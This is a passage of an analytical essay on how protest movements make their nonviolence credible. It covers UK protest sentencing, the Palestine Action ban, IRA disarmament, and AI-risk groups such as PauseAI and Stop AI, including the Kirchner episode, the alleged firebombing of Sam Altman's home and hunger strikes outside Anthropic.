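British judges have described an informal bargain with people who break the law out of conscience. Lord Hoffmann set it out in a 2006 case, which the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026). Protesters act with a sense of proportion, avoid excessive damage and "vouch the sincerity of their beliefs by accepting the penalties imposed by the law". In return, the police and prosecutors show restraint, and courts take the protesters' motives into account when sentencing them.

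In July 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam to five years in prison and four other Just Stop Oil activists to four years each for planning the blockade of the M25 motorway. Part of the evidence came from an undercover newspaper reporter who had joined an online recruitment call and passed a recording to the police. Open meetings can help a group show that it is peaceful, but they also make its members easier to prosecute.

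On appeal, the court cut Hallam's sentence to four years, two others to three years, and the other two to two and a half years, according to Landmark Chambers' *Court reduces manifestly excessive sentences for Just Stop Oil M25 conspirators*. DrillOrDrop's *Appeal court cuts prison sentences for six climate activists* (2025) reported that the court heard 16 activists' cases together and left ten sentences unchanged. Two of those ten sentences were for women who had thrown soup at a Van Gogh painting. According to Ni Chearnaigh (2026), the court applied the principle that conscientious motives are relevant to the sentence in every such case because they affect how much a protester is to blame, so a judge may not ignore them altogether.

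The M25 sentences were unusually long. *Prison 'used more' for climate, genocide activists* (Montague, 2026) describes a report that counted 286 cases since 2019 in which British courts jailed climate and Palestine protesters. In the 256 cases that the researchers could verify, the jail time totalled 136 years, or a little over six months each. Defend Our Juries, which co-published the report, campaigns on the protesters' side, but the average is still a useful comparison for the M25 sentences.

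Long sentences for open protest can make secrecy more attractive. Suppose a protester who waits for the police is certain to get three years, while a saboteur who flees has a one in five chance of being caught and would then get six. The saboteur's expected sentence is 1.2 years, so she has less to fear from the courts than the protester. If the protester expected a month in jail, openness would be much safer. Judges also have other things to consider, such as the thousands of drivers a motorway blockade traps. The threat of prison may also have helped to end Just Stop Oil's campaign. But a state that wants activists to act openly needs to punish open protest much less severely than sabotage.

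Courts reward one form of accepting responsibility, the guilty plea. Just Stop Oil (2026) reports that a judge in Oxford told two supporters who had sprayed a historic library with orange paint that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty. They did not go to prison. Courts offer something similar to burglars, mainly because a guilty plea saves time, so activists can infer little from the offer about whether the judge believed they were peaceful.

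### The ban on Palestine Action

The litigation over the ban on Palestine Action gives the fullest recent account of what British officials and judges accept as evidence of nonviolence. The group, which attacked the premises of arms companies that it linked to Israel, was not a risk-focused movement.

Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the home secretary can ban an organisation she believes is concerned in terrorism. The Act's definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property done to influence the government and advance a political or ideological cause. Someone who wrecked a British data centre to change AI policy could therefore legally be a terrorist without having hurt anyone. Officials knew of no earlier case of a home secretary banning an organisation for property damage.

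The ban on Palestine Action took effect on 5 July 2025, about two weeks after activists damaged two military aircraft at an air force base. It made belonging to the group or inviting support for it a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Three judges found the ban unlawful in February 2026, but five Court of Appeal judges reversed that decision in June. The Supreme Court heard a further appeal on 4 and 5 November and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026).

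Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, argued that it was a nonviolent protest group in the tradition of the suffragettes. Her lawyers pointed out that officials classed only three of its 385 actions over five years as terrorism. That proportion, less than 1%, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group willing to hurt people might also spend most of its time on paint and blockades. The group's response to the three worst incidents is more revealing.

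The Court of Appeal noted that Palestine Action had never disowned or condemned any of the three actions, and had praised those who took part. One of the actions had involved violence against security staff and police officers. The judges also relied on the group's manual, which advised small secret cells on how to avoid detection. They reasoned that people who follow that advice do not show their sincerity by accepting punishment. Officials had also counted the group's online training sessions against it because they thought the sessions taught its strategy of direct action.

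Ammori disputes the description of the group as covert. She told Middle East Eye's *A fantasy* that in most of its actions, such as occupying factory roofs, people expected to be arrested and were willing to bear the consequences. If so, the group used both open and secret methods, and outsiders could not predict how it would behave in secret actions from how it behaved in open ones. The court also found that her evidence contained "surprisingly little information" about how the group was organised. It is hard for a court to believe a group's promise when the group conceals who could enforce it.

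The court's comparison with the suffragettes is less convincing. It described them as operating openly, but some of them carried out a secret campaign of arson and bombing from 1912 to 1914. British judges now praise a movement that would probably fail their own test, so activists might conclude that people will eventually forgive secret violence if the cause wins. But few of the suffragettes' contemporaries forgave it, and later forgiveness doesn't help a group that needs officials' trust now.

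Both courts rejected the claim that Palestine Action was nonviolent, but they disagreed about the ban. The first court thought the group's terrorist acts had not yet reached a scale that justified it. The Court of Appeal gave more weight to the home secretary's forecast that the group would escalate, and upheld the ban while accepting that her decision might have been borderline. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)* (2026) lists this deference among three main reasons for the result, along with the group's character and the lawful protest that the ban still allowed. Where the law leaves such forecasts to ministers, a movement has to convince them before an emergency that it will not escalate, because a court may later decide only whether their fear was reasonable.

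The ban also removed the reward for restraint, because a supporter who would never damage anything now risks prosecution too. Police have arrested more than 3,000 people since it began, many of them for holding signs. Keenan and Smith (2026) note in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* that the pending charges for showing support will fall away if the Supreme Court finds the ban unlawful. Shehadi (2026) reported in *Palestine Action makes final appeal to UK's Supreme Court* that a new direct action group has claimed responsibility for a raid on a defence company. Officials who ban one organisation may soon have to judge another that has no record.

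### Greenpeace and liability for training

Nonviolence training is among the better signs that a group intends to keep its promise, but in North Dakota a company used it as evidence against a group that had helped pay for it. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock reservation to oppose the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Most were peaceful, though some damaged equipment and fought with police. Greenpeace USA sent supplies and helped pay for Indigenous trainers who taught nonviolent direct action at the camps.

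The pipeline's owner, Energy Transfer, sued Greenpeace USA and two related Greenpeace organisations. Its lawyers said the training was part of a plan to organise and fund unlawful disruption. Greenpeace replied that it had played a small part in a protest led by Indigenous people, and that the training taught people to stay safe and calm confrontations. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a course in direct action may teach people both to keep their temper and to block a road.

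In March 2025 a jury found Greenpeace liable and awarded more than $660 million. The judge reduced this to about $345 million in October 2025, and Greenpeace has continued to contest the award, partly through a countersuit in the Netherlands. The verdict covered defamation, trespass, conspiracy and other claims, so it does not show that jurors thought the training was wrong in itself.

In a 1982 case about a civil rights boycott in Mississippi, the US Supreme Court held that people are not liable for others' violence merely because they belong to the same movement. Organisers could still be liable if they had authorised, directed or ratified unlawful acts. Promptly condemning an attack makes it harder to claim afterwards that the group ratified it.

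Even a small risk of such a verdict could deter a group from paying for trainers. If sponsoring a course carries a one in 1,000 chance of a $345 million judgment, the expected loss is $345,000, far more than most courses cost. A small group with no assets has less to fear because it couldn't pay, so the risk falls mainly on the large, established organisations that are best able to provide good training. Nobody seems to have measured how many have stopped providing it.

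Groups can lower the risk of being sued over their training by teaching de-escalation separately from blockade techniques and keeping a written record of what each course covered. But legislators could do more by protecting people who teach others to stay calm and nonviolent. Without that protection, companies that sue over training may face angrier and less disciplined crowds.

### Giving up weapons in Northern Ireland

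The most thorough test of a promise to give up violence took place in Northern Ireland, where the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and its loyalist opponents had fought since around 1970. In January 1996 an international panel led by former US senator George Mitchell proposed six principles that parties would have to accept before joining peace talks. The parties would commit to exclusively peaceful means, the total disarmament of paramilitary groups, and independent verification of that disarmament. They would also renounce force and oppose its use by others, try to change any agreement only by peaceful methods, and help to stop "punishment" killings and beatings.

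At first, accepting the principles did little to make a promise of nonviolence credible. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, accepted them in September 1997. Within days the IRA said it would have problems with parts of them, and that what Sinn Féin signed was a matter for Sinn Féin. But the principles gave the British and Irish governments a rule they could enforce. The governments suspended Sinn Féin from the talks for a few weeks in early 1998 after police blamed the IRA for two killings. A loyalist party had left the talks a month earlier, when it was about to be expelled for similar reasons.

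A few months after the parties reached agreement in April 1998, a splinter group called the Real IRA killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh. In Kydd and Walter's model, such an attack can wreck trust, but this one did not end the peace process. The bombers were known to have broken with the IRA's leaders, and Sinn Féin's president, Gerry Adams, condemned the attack without qualification, so outsiders had good reason to treat the bombers as his opponents.

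Disarmament took much longer. In 2000 the IRA let two international statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari and Cyril Ramaphosa, inspect some of its arms dumps, and they returned later to check that nobody had used the weapons. In September 2005 an independent commission led by a retired Canadian general, John de Chastelain, reported that the IRA had put all its arms beyond use. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister had also witnessed the disarmament. The commission compared the weapons it saw with the security services' estimates of the IRA's arsenal, so a large hidden stockpile would probably have shown up as a shortfall.

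This still did not convince everyone. Ian Paisley, leader of the largest unionist party, had demanded photographs, which the IRA refused because it thought they would be humiliating. The clergymen were a compromise, since they could tell each community what they had seen without producing a picture of surrender. An honest group may reject a good test because of how it would look, and a mediator can sometimes find another test that reveals nearly as much.

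A separate body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, monitored the paramilitary groups' behavior and published 26 reports between 2004 and 2011. Its members included a former London police commander and a former deputy head of the CIA. The commission tried to distinguish crimes that paramilitary leaders had approved from those that their followers had committed on their own. After it reported in October 2006 that the IRA's leaders had given up terrorism, it became easier for Paisley to justify sharing power with Sinn Féin, which he did the following May.

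The IRA gave up scarce weapons that it could not quickly replace, and officials could estimate how many it had. A group that has never had weapons can't do the same. If inspectors searched groups that have always claimed to be peaceful, all the restrained ones would pass, but so might 99% of the unrestrained ones, because a lone attacker can get what he needs later. In that case, if the probability that a group is restrained starts at 90%, passing the search raises it to only 90.1%.

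Such a group could more usefully copy the second half by admitting independent monitors. Its monitors would lack the intelligence files and police contacts that made the Northern Irish reports authoritative. But the group would be asking for much less trust than the IRA, which wanted its political allies to share in governing people it had recently been trying to kill.

### Which signals states rewarded

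States conceded most to groups whose restraint someone else had checked. Sinn Féin entered government after years of inspection, and courts quashed the Nottingham activists' convictions only because secret recordings came to light. Judges also gave some credit for limited damage and conscientious motives, though in Britain this often shortened a prison sentence rather than preventing one.

Codes of conduct and general declarations of nonviolence did very little by themselves to win trust. They did not stop the police from arresting Bari, German prosecutors from charging Letzte Generation or a jury from finding against Greenpeace. Evidence against a movement's promise had more effect than evidence for it, as the earlier calculation about condemning an attack predicts. Palestine Action's refusal to disown three incidents hurt it more than its several hundred lesser actions helped.

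The timing of these decisions puts peaceful groups at a disadvantage. Police and ministers decide within hours or days of an attack, based on what they already believe about a movement, while the courts that weigh the evidence properly may take years. A group that wants its record to influence those early decisions has to make sure officials have seen it before an attack.

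## The record of AI-risk groups from 2023 to 2026

The groups that protest against advanced AI had a record of less than three years when someone attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how people who feared the technology had long preferred to work behind the scenes, in safety research at AI companies or in government and think tanks. Public protest brought in people the new groups didn't know, and the groups had to decide what these newcomers could do in their name.

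### PauseAI, Stop AI and the split over lawbreaking

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. At PauseAI's deliberately tame protests, people stand in one place and someone may give a speech. Volunteers may not block a street, chain themselves to a door or damage property, which the group counts as violence.

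Participants in PauseAI's protests agree to a published code of conduct that includes the promise, "I will not engage in any form of physical or verbal aggression". They also agree to obey the law, to report threatening behaviour to organisers or the police immediately, and to talk about solutions rather than doom. The code's stated reason for nonviolence is the strategic one that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". A promise made for strategic reasons could be dropped if the strategy changed, but the ban has no exceptions, and a group with something to hide would have reason to avoid a duty to report other members.

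Two people in PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law openly to draw attention to the danger. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The group blocked entrances to company offices and chained doors shut. On its website, quoted by UnHerd, it calls nonviolent resistance "the only answer".

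Elmore's decision is good evidence that PauseAI enforces its rules, because she gave up two energetic organisers over sit-ins when no attack in the news was pressing her to act. The drawback was that the two men started their own group, where nobody could hold them to PauseAI's code. Greenpeace had the same problem with Paul Watson.

PauseAI US said in November 2025 that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. But Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that PauseAI organised a 2024 protest with the man Stop AI later named as a possible danger. Both statements can be true if the protest took place before Stop AI began. Still, a group that disowns someone would do better to disclose its past links with him, because reporters will find them anyway.

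Stop AI accepted the legal consequences of its protests. Police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking OpenAI's doors in February 2025. That autumn, an investigator from the public defender's office served Altman on stage at an event in San Francisco with a subpoena to appear at the protesters' trial. The group wanted a jury to hear about the threat of extinction. Its reliance on the courts to confront an opponent is some evidence of restraint.

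The group's language was less reassuring. The same February, a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, a community that has funded much of the work on AI risk. The protester called one speaker, who chairs a trust that oversees Anthropic, a "murderer". PauseAI's code would have forbidden this as verbal aggression. Most people think force against a murderer is sometimes justified, so a group that uses the word gives an unstable listener one premise of an argument for violence.

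### Sam Kirchner's break with Stop AI

By late 2025, Stop AI's members disagreed about how frightening their message should be. The group had marched behind a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". In October, members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who felt a duty to warn people but thought that people shut down when they are very frightened. On 16 November, Kirchner argued with other organisers over the wording for a demonstration and walked out of a planning meeting. Hall says that Kirchner came to him that evening to ask for access to the group's money, and hit him several times in the head when Hall refused.

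According to Hall, Kirchner apologised the next day but also said he was finished with nonviolence. Members say they then called the police and that nothing came of it. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and dealt with the matter privately for a few days. Then he missed a court hearing over an earlier blockade. Members found his apartment unlocked and empty, called the police again and warned several AI companies.

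On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. An employee told colleagues that an activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. Techdirt reported that the company asked staff to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo.

Accounts of the threat differ. Goldman reports that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Members of Stop AI told UnHerd that they knew of no specific threat. City Journal mentions an emergency call about a man making threats near one of the offices, but could not establish whether the man was Kirchner. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested the allegations.

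The main problem in Kirchner's case was that his commitment to nonviolence didn't last. He had often stated it in public, and his friends believed him. He may well have been sincere at the time, and if so, no test of sincerity in 2024 would have caught him. His reasons for it seem to have stopped convincing him. He was exasperated by the movement's slow progress, and he talked often about the possibility that AI would kill his sister.

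Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the organisers, told UnHerd that she could see he was depressed and wanted to help, but that he was always guarded. His friends therefore noticed distress, not talk of violence. A code of conduct does not cover distress, and PauseAI's rule about reporting threats would not have applied to him until that Sunday evening.

Critics often urge these groups to tone down their warnings. Stop AI was doing so when Kirchner broke with it, and Hall thought the change had made Kirchner feel betrayed and scared. A softer message may attract calmer recruits but drive out the founder who cared most about the old one. That is no reason to keep a frightening message, but leaders who drop one should first talk privately to the people who will take it worst.

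Stop AI reported its own co-founder to the police and to the companies it was trying to shut down, which an unrestrained group would hardly ever do. It can fairly be criticised for letting days pass between Hall's injury and the warning to the companies. A rule agreed in advance would probably have shortened the delay, since an assault and a renunciation of nonviolence within a day of each other should be enough to trigger a warning. But a warning can also harm the person it concerns. Kirchner may never have meant to attack anyone, and a frightened man has less reason to come home once he learns that several companies have his name.

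The group changed a good deal afterwards. Five people now share the leadership, and members of Extinction Rebellion have been advising it on how activists can look after one another. At its last public event of 2025, a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, a speaker asked that everyone's life be protected, including the lives of AI company employees, and said, "We think their lives are sacred and important too." This gave a moral reason for restraint, which the claim on the group's website did not. Outsiders can dismiss the statement as easy to say, but it most needs to persuade the group's own members, and those at the vigil heard it.

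Stop AI later said that it removed both founders in 2025. This is less informative than it sounds, because UnHerd reports that Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes, three months before Kirchner's alleged assault. Reichstadter's known offences are blockades, and he also allegedly returned to OpenAI's premises after a judge had ordered him to stay away. Naming him alongside Kirchner in a statement about violence could lead readers to suspect him of violence, which nobody has accused him of.

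### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In *Criminal Complaint*, Villalobos (2026), an FBI agent, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas and threw an incendiary device at Altman's home on 10 April 2026, causing a fire but no injuries. Moreno-Gama then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside.

The complaint also describes a document that police say they took from him. Its apparent author wrote that, since he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". The "message" here is the call for violence, not the warning about AI, but the reasoning resembles the taunt that peaceful believers can't really mean what they say. If frightened people are told that only violence would prove their sincerity, one of them may try to prove it that way.

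Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both groups. He posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public server, about one every three weeks. PauseAI said that none "contained explicit calls to violence". On 3 December 2025, a little over four months before the attack, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", words that a peaceful organiser could also have posted before a march.

Several months before the attack, he had also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says that it answered with a firm yes and that he never took part in the forum again.

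Moderation worked as intended. If the groups' accounts are right, he found no audience for violence in either place, and nobody there could have helped or joined him. The rule was clear enough that a newcomer could learn it by asking one question.

But the firm answer also ended the conversation. Few people ask in advance whether they may talk about violence, and someone who does may want to discuss an idea that frightens him. A moderator could have given the same answer in public and then taken five minutes to ask him privately why he wanted to know, even if he might not have replied and volunteers are not trained as psychiatrists.

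Each group also saw only part of his behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one forum member in 10,000 is a future attacker. Attackers are five times as likely as other members to announce that it is time to act, and 50 times as likely to ask whether talk of violence is allowed. The announcement alone raises the probability that a member is dangerous to 0.05%, and the question alone raises it to 0.5%. If the two signs are independent, both together raise it to about 2.4%. That is too low to justify calling the police, but high enough that someone should talk to the member.

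PauseAI and Stop AI are not on good terms, and PauseAI US keeps its organising channels separate from the global server. PauseAI and Stop AI could still agree on one contact in each group for worrying cases. This arrangement could become a shared blacklist of people who have said nothing unlawful, so it should cover only requests for help with a named case.

Friends and relatives may not have been able to stop him either. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that his lawyer told a bail hearing in May that he had strong support from family and church. The prosecutor replied that this support had not prevented weeks of planning. The judge accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

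Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. He also faces two federal charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says prosecutors will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of trial. His lawyer was not asking for that at the time, but said he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

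His lawyer also said that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger, according to Newsday (2026). If so, he and Kirchner both had peaceful public records, so an organiser who vetted either of them a year earlier would probably have let him in.

The two groups come out differently on sincerity, durability and control.

| Question | PauseAI and PauseAI US | Stop AI |
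|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Strong: Elmore expelled organisers over sit-ins, well before any scandal | Strong since November 2025, when it reported a co-founder |
| Durability | Untested by a serious defeat, though a ban on all lawbreaking leaves little room to drift | Weak in its first two years; the new leaders have had about a year |
| Control | Good over volunteers, whom it vets, and poor over a server that anyone can join | Poor over its founders, and quick to answer a stranger |

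PauseAI has the better record, but it chose an easier task. It does not blockade buildings, so it rarely has to decide how much anger to tolerate among blockaders. Stop AI attracts people who already think lawful protest is too slow, so it would face more risk even if it moderated just as carefully.

A third group, ControlAI, avoids most of these problems because it holds no demonstrations. It lobbies, advertises, and has collected signatures from British members of parliament for a statement on extinction. Officials have little reason to fear its supporters. But a lobbying group only confirms to someone in despair about AI that the danger is real, while PauseAI can at least give him a protest to join and introduce him to other people.

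### Whether warnings of extinction radicalise people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, blames the warnings themselves. She told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent. Her example was a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but complains that people who issue such warnings avoid responsibility for listeners who act on them.

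Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, thinks critics too easily confuse groups that want to regulate AI with groups that want to destroy technology. He says the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about how machines were disrupting their lives. He expects that ignoring today's groups would feed resentment and push a few people to extremes, and he thinks it is wrong to blame the groups for violence merely because they exist.

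Elmore expects the confusion to fade as AI becomes a major public issue and people learn to tell the groups apart. She may be too hopeful, since even the well-known 15-M movement lost support after the Barcelona riots.

Weiss-Blatt's account implies that violence should follow surges of alarming publicity, while Lubrano's implies that it should follow rejections, such as the defeat of a bill. The two known cases don't show which is right. Kirchner feared for his sister, which fits Weiss-Blatt's account, but he was also angry at the slow pace of change, which fits Lubrano's. Moreno-Gama's document had a section on extinction, but his lawyers would say that psychosis explains more than any argument does.

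Some of the best support for Weiss-Blatt comes from people she criticises, who knew Kirchner and had no interest in making the movement look bad. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, reacted to Kirchner's disappearance by pleading with others to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn also thinks that dread of catastrophe drove Kirchner away.

Her argument is weaker on what would have happened without the warnings. A warning may turn a peaceful person violent, or it may only give a target to someone who would have hurt somebody anyway. An AI company's staff are in danger either way, but speakers should change what they say if warnings create violence, whereas groups would do more good by learning to recognise people in crisis if warnings mostly redirect it. Illness seems to have mattered in at least one of the two cases, which gives some support to the view that warnings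 mostly redirect violence.

People would still hear the warning if the movement went silent. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) notes that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity. A frightened 20-year-old can read that without meeting an activist. He is probably safer if he then finds a group with a rule against violence, provided the group doesn't frighten him further. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the group's work matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

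People who sincerely expect extinction can't be asked to hide it, but they can avoid endorsing an attack, even as a figure of speech. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hired the podcast host John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted with him soon afterwards, when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. The centre acted quickly, but it might have avoided the problem by listening to his programme before hiring him. By November he had started his own organisation to warn the public about extinction.

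People also look for violence mostly among their rivals. In 2025 Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, warned that its members might start to discuss targeted killings, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. Torres was then one of the most prominent supporters of Stop AI, whose co-founder, Kirchner, later frightened OpenAI into a lockdown. Transformer reports that Torres denounced Kirchner's actions. The warning wasn't foolish, but it was about the wrong group, and members of any group can likewise overlook the risk of violence among their friends.

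### Protesters with other motives

Many people protest against AI companies for reasons other than the risk of extinction. In early November 2026, about a dozen activists occupied the lobby of Anthropic's New York office while others chanted outside. Pak (2026), in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*, names three groups that work on climate and community issues. They objected to AI billionaires and to the company's plan to go public.

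Opposition to data centres has different causes. Local residents worry about their surroundings, and one monitoring project had recorded a sharp rise in such campaigns by mid-2025. If someone damages a data centre because of noise or electricity bills, the incident is not evidence of whether people who fear extinction keep their promises. A count of "anti-AI attacks" that mixes these motives will make every group look more dangerous than its members are. Researchers can sort incidents by what the attacker wrote or said beforehand, and should leave a case unclassified if the attacker gave no reason.

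AI-risk groups sometimes deliberately take up other concerns about AI. Kaufmyn says that Stop AI now talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction. A broader movement is likely to attract more moderate people, but it also becomes responsible for more strangers, some of whom will bring habits from other campaigns. Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed chalk slogans on Meta's New York windows in 2025. In early 2026 Extinction Rebellion's co-founder Roger Hallam announced a British group called Pull the Plug, which wants ordinary people to have a say over AI. His record in earlier movements suggests that the group will test how far disruptive protest can go.

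A narrow demand can suit a movement that wants to stay peaceful. In July 2026, marchers in San Francisco walked from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. They asked the head of every major AI company to promise a pause if all the others credibly did the same. Supporters could count one chief executive's promise as progress, even without a treaty. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but admired this demand.

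Civil disobedience continued. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at its San Francisco headquarters, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). Four days later, a man began a hunger strike outside the same building.

### Hunger strikes as signals

Reichstadter began the first hunger strike against Anthropic on 1 September 2025, after leaving Stop AI. He sat outside the company's headquarters and delivered a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing the most advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, soon began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Neither company answered publicly. Trazzi stopped first, and Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes.

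The fast showed Reichstadter's resolve, and his repeated choice of similar protests is evidence of his restraint. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. He lost on all of these issues, and each time he turned to another method that mainly endangered himself. He and Kirchner founded the same group, held much the same belief about AI and met the same indifference, but only Kirchner is accused of hitting anybody, so the belief that AI threatens extinction can't by itself explain the difference.

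A company's security staff would still have found his closing statement hard to interpret. He wrote that people with everything at stake "cannot stand by" while a "malignant conspiracy" flourished. Readers who knew his history would expect another sit-in, but others might wonder what he would do after a failed hunger strike. A striker can easily settle that doubt by announcing, before he starts, what he will do if nobody responds.

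Elliot Callender, who began his hunger strike on 23 November 2026, did something close to this. He published eight conditions, any one of which would end it. For example, Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or halt its AI work and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Governments could ratify a treaty that stops AI research, or state or federal authorities could use executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that the strike became topical because Anthropic had just told regulators that its technology had passed a threshold calling for precautions against recursive self-improvement.

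The other four conditions don't depend on the company or a government giving in. Callender would stop if he found a better use for his time, somebody produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, public infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or his health fell below limits he had set. Because of these conditions, Anthropic can expect him to stop before he dies, which weakens the strike as a threat but also makes it more reassuring. Someone who has planned how to give up without winning is less likely to feel that he has only desperate options left. But outsiders can't check most of these conditions, since only Callender knows his health limits and can decide what counts as a better use of his time.

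Anthropic has reason to refuse even the product warning, the easiest of Callender's demands to meet, if it wants to avoid more hunger strikes outside its office. Callender has said that if Anthropic agreed, he would take the same demand to OpenAI. Other strikers would also see that fasting works. Anthropic still has reason to talk to him. It had not responded to Davis's request for comment when his article appeared.

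Some people who share the strikers' fears object to hunger strikes. One commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a discussion of the 2025 strike, argued that the strike would mostly attract attention from people who already agreed. The commenter suspected that its hidden purpose was to show "fealty" to other radicals, and feared that others would harm themselves to get the same attention. Another commenter replied that effective altruists dismiss hunger strikes too quickly.

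If the first commenter is right, a hunger strike is aimed at the movement's own members, and a company learns very little from it. It could also start a contest in which each activist has to suffer more than the last to gain respect. Some activists have already copied others. Reichstadter inspired Trazzi, and a second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving several others sat with him around a table of empty plates. But fasting harms no one except the people who do it. If a few of the imitators would otherwise have considered something worse, the imitation makes the public safer, at some danger to the strikers. Nobody has studied whether this happens.

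The movement could lower the danger without condemning the strikers. Friends can insist on a doctor the striker doesn't choose, and agree with him beforehand on a weight or blood test result at which they will ask him to eat. An independent doctor would also make the health limit more credible to outsiders. Callender was still fasting on 2 December 2026, according to Pho. He had said he could go for 40 days or more, which would take him to New Year's Day.

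## AI companies and their critics: promises on both sides

AI companies and their critics deal with each other repeatedly, so each side can later reward or punish what the other does now. Anthropic, for example, will have to decide how to treat the next hunger striker, and activists will remember how it treated Callender. Game theorists call this a repeated game. Two parties who would cheat each other in a single encounter may keep their promises in a repeated game, because each would lose the other's future cooperation by cheating.

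Companies fear attacks and may blame all their critics if one happens. Advocates fear surveillance, lawsuits and being ignored. Neither side can see clearly what the other is doing. When someone threatens a company's staff, the company doesn't know whether an organisation encouraged him. Activists can read a company's job advertisement for an intelligence analyst but not the analyst's files. If each side wrongly concluded in one year out of ten that the other had broken a promise, and these errors were independent, the chance of five years without a false alarm would be only about 35%.

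### How long contact can last

An AI company that agrees to regular contact with a peaceful movement could set a broad or narrow rule for ending it. Under a broad rule, the company ends contact after any attack by anyone near the movement. If the chance of such an attack is 20% a year, contact lasts five years on average (1/0.20). Under a narrow rule, the company ends contact only if an organisation in the movement has helped or hidden an attacker. If the chance of that is 5% a year, contact lasts 20 years on average.

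The narrow rule also gives the movement more reason to control its members. In the table below, the burden of careful moderation and training equals a quarter of the value the movement gets from a year's contact. Neglecting moderation and training adds five percentage points to the yearly chance that contact ends.

| Rule | Movement's conduct | Yearly chance that contact ends | Average duration | Total value, in years of contact |
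|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Careful | 20% | 5 years | 3.75 |
| Broad | Careless | 25% | 4 years | 4 |
| Narrow | Careful | 5% | 20 years | 15 |
| Narrow | Careless | 10% | 10 years | 10 |

Under the broad rule, the movement does slightly better by being careless, because events outside its control will probably end its contact with the company soon anyway. A company that blames a whole movement for every attack may therefore get less help in preventing the next one.

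The narrow rule is easier to evade. An organisation that helped an attacker will try to conceal it, so the company may keep talking to a guilty group. The company can reduce this risk by asking groups to keep records of complaints, and by treating a group that fails to pass on a known threat as if it had hidden an attacker.

The table also assumes that contact stays valuable indefinitely, which many people in this dispute don't believe. If a movement thinks that AI will have killed everyone within three years, being careful under the narrow rule is worth about 2.1 years of contact to it, and being careless is worth about 2.7. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice only for a group that expects contact to be useful for at least 15 years. Companies may also place less value on a long relationship, since Platformer reports that their chief executives are more convinced than ever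 that powerful AI will arrive within a few years. Both sides would be safer relying mainly on promises that outsiders can check within weeks, rather than on each other's fear of losing future cooperation.

### What advocates have done

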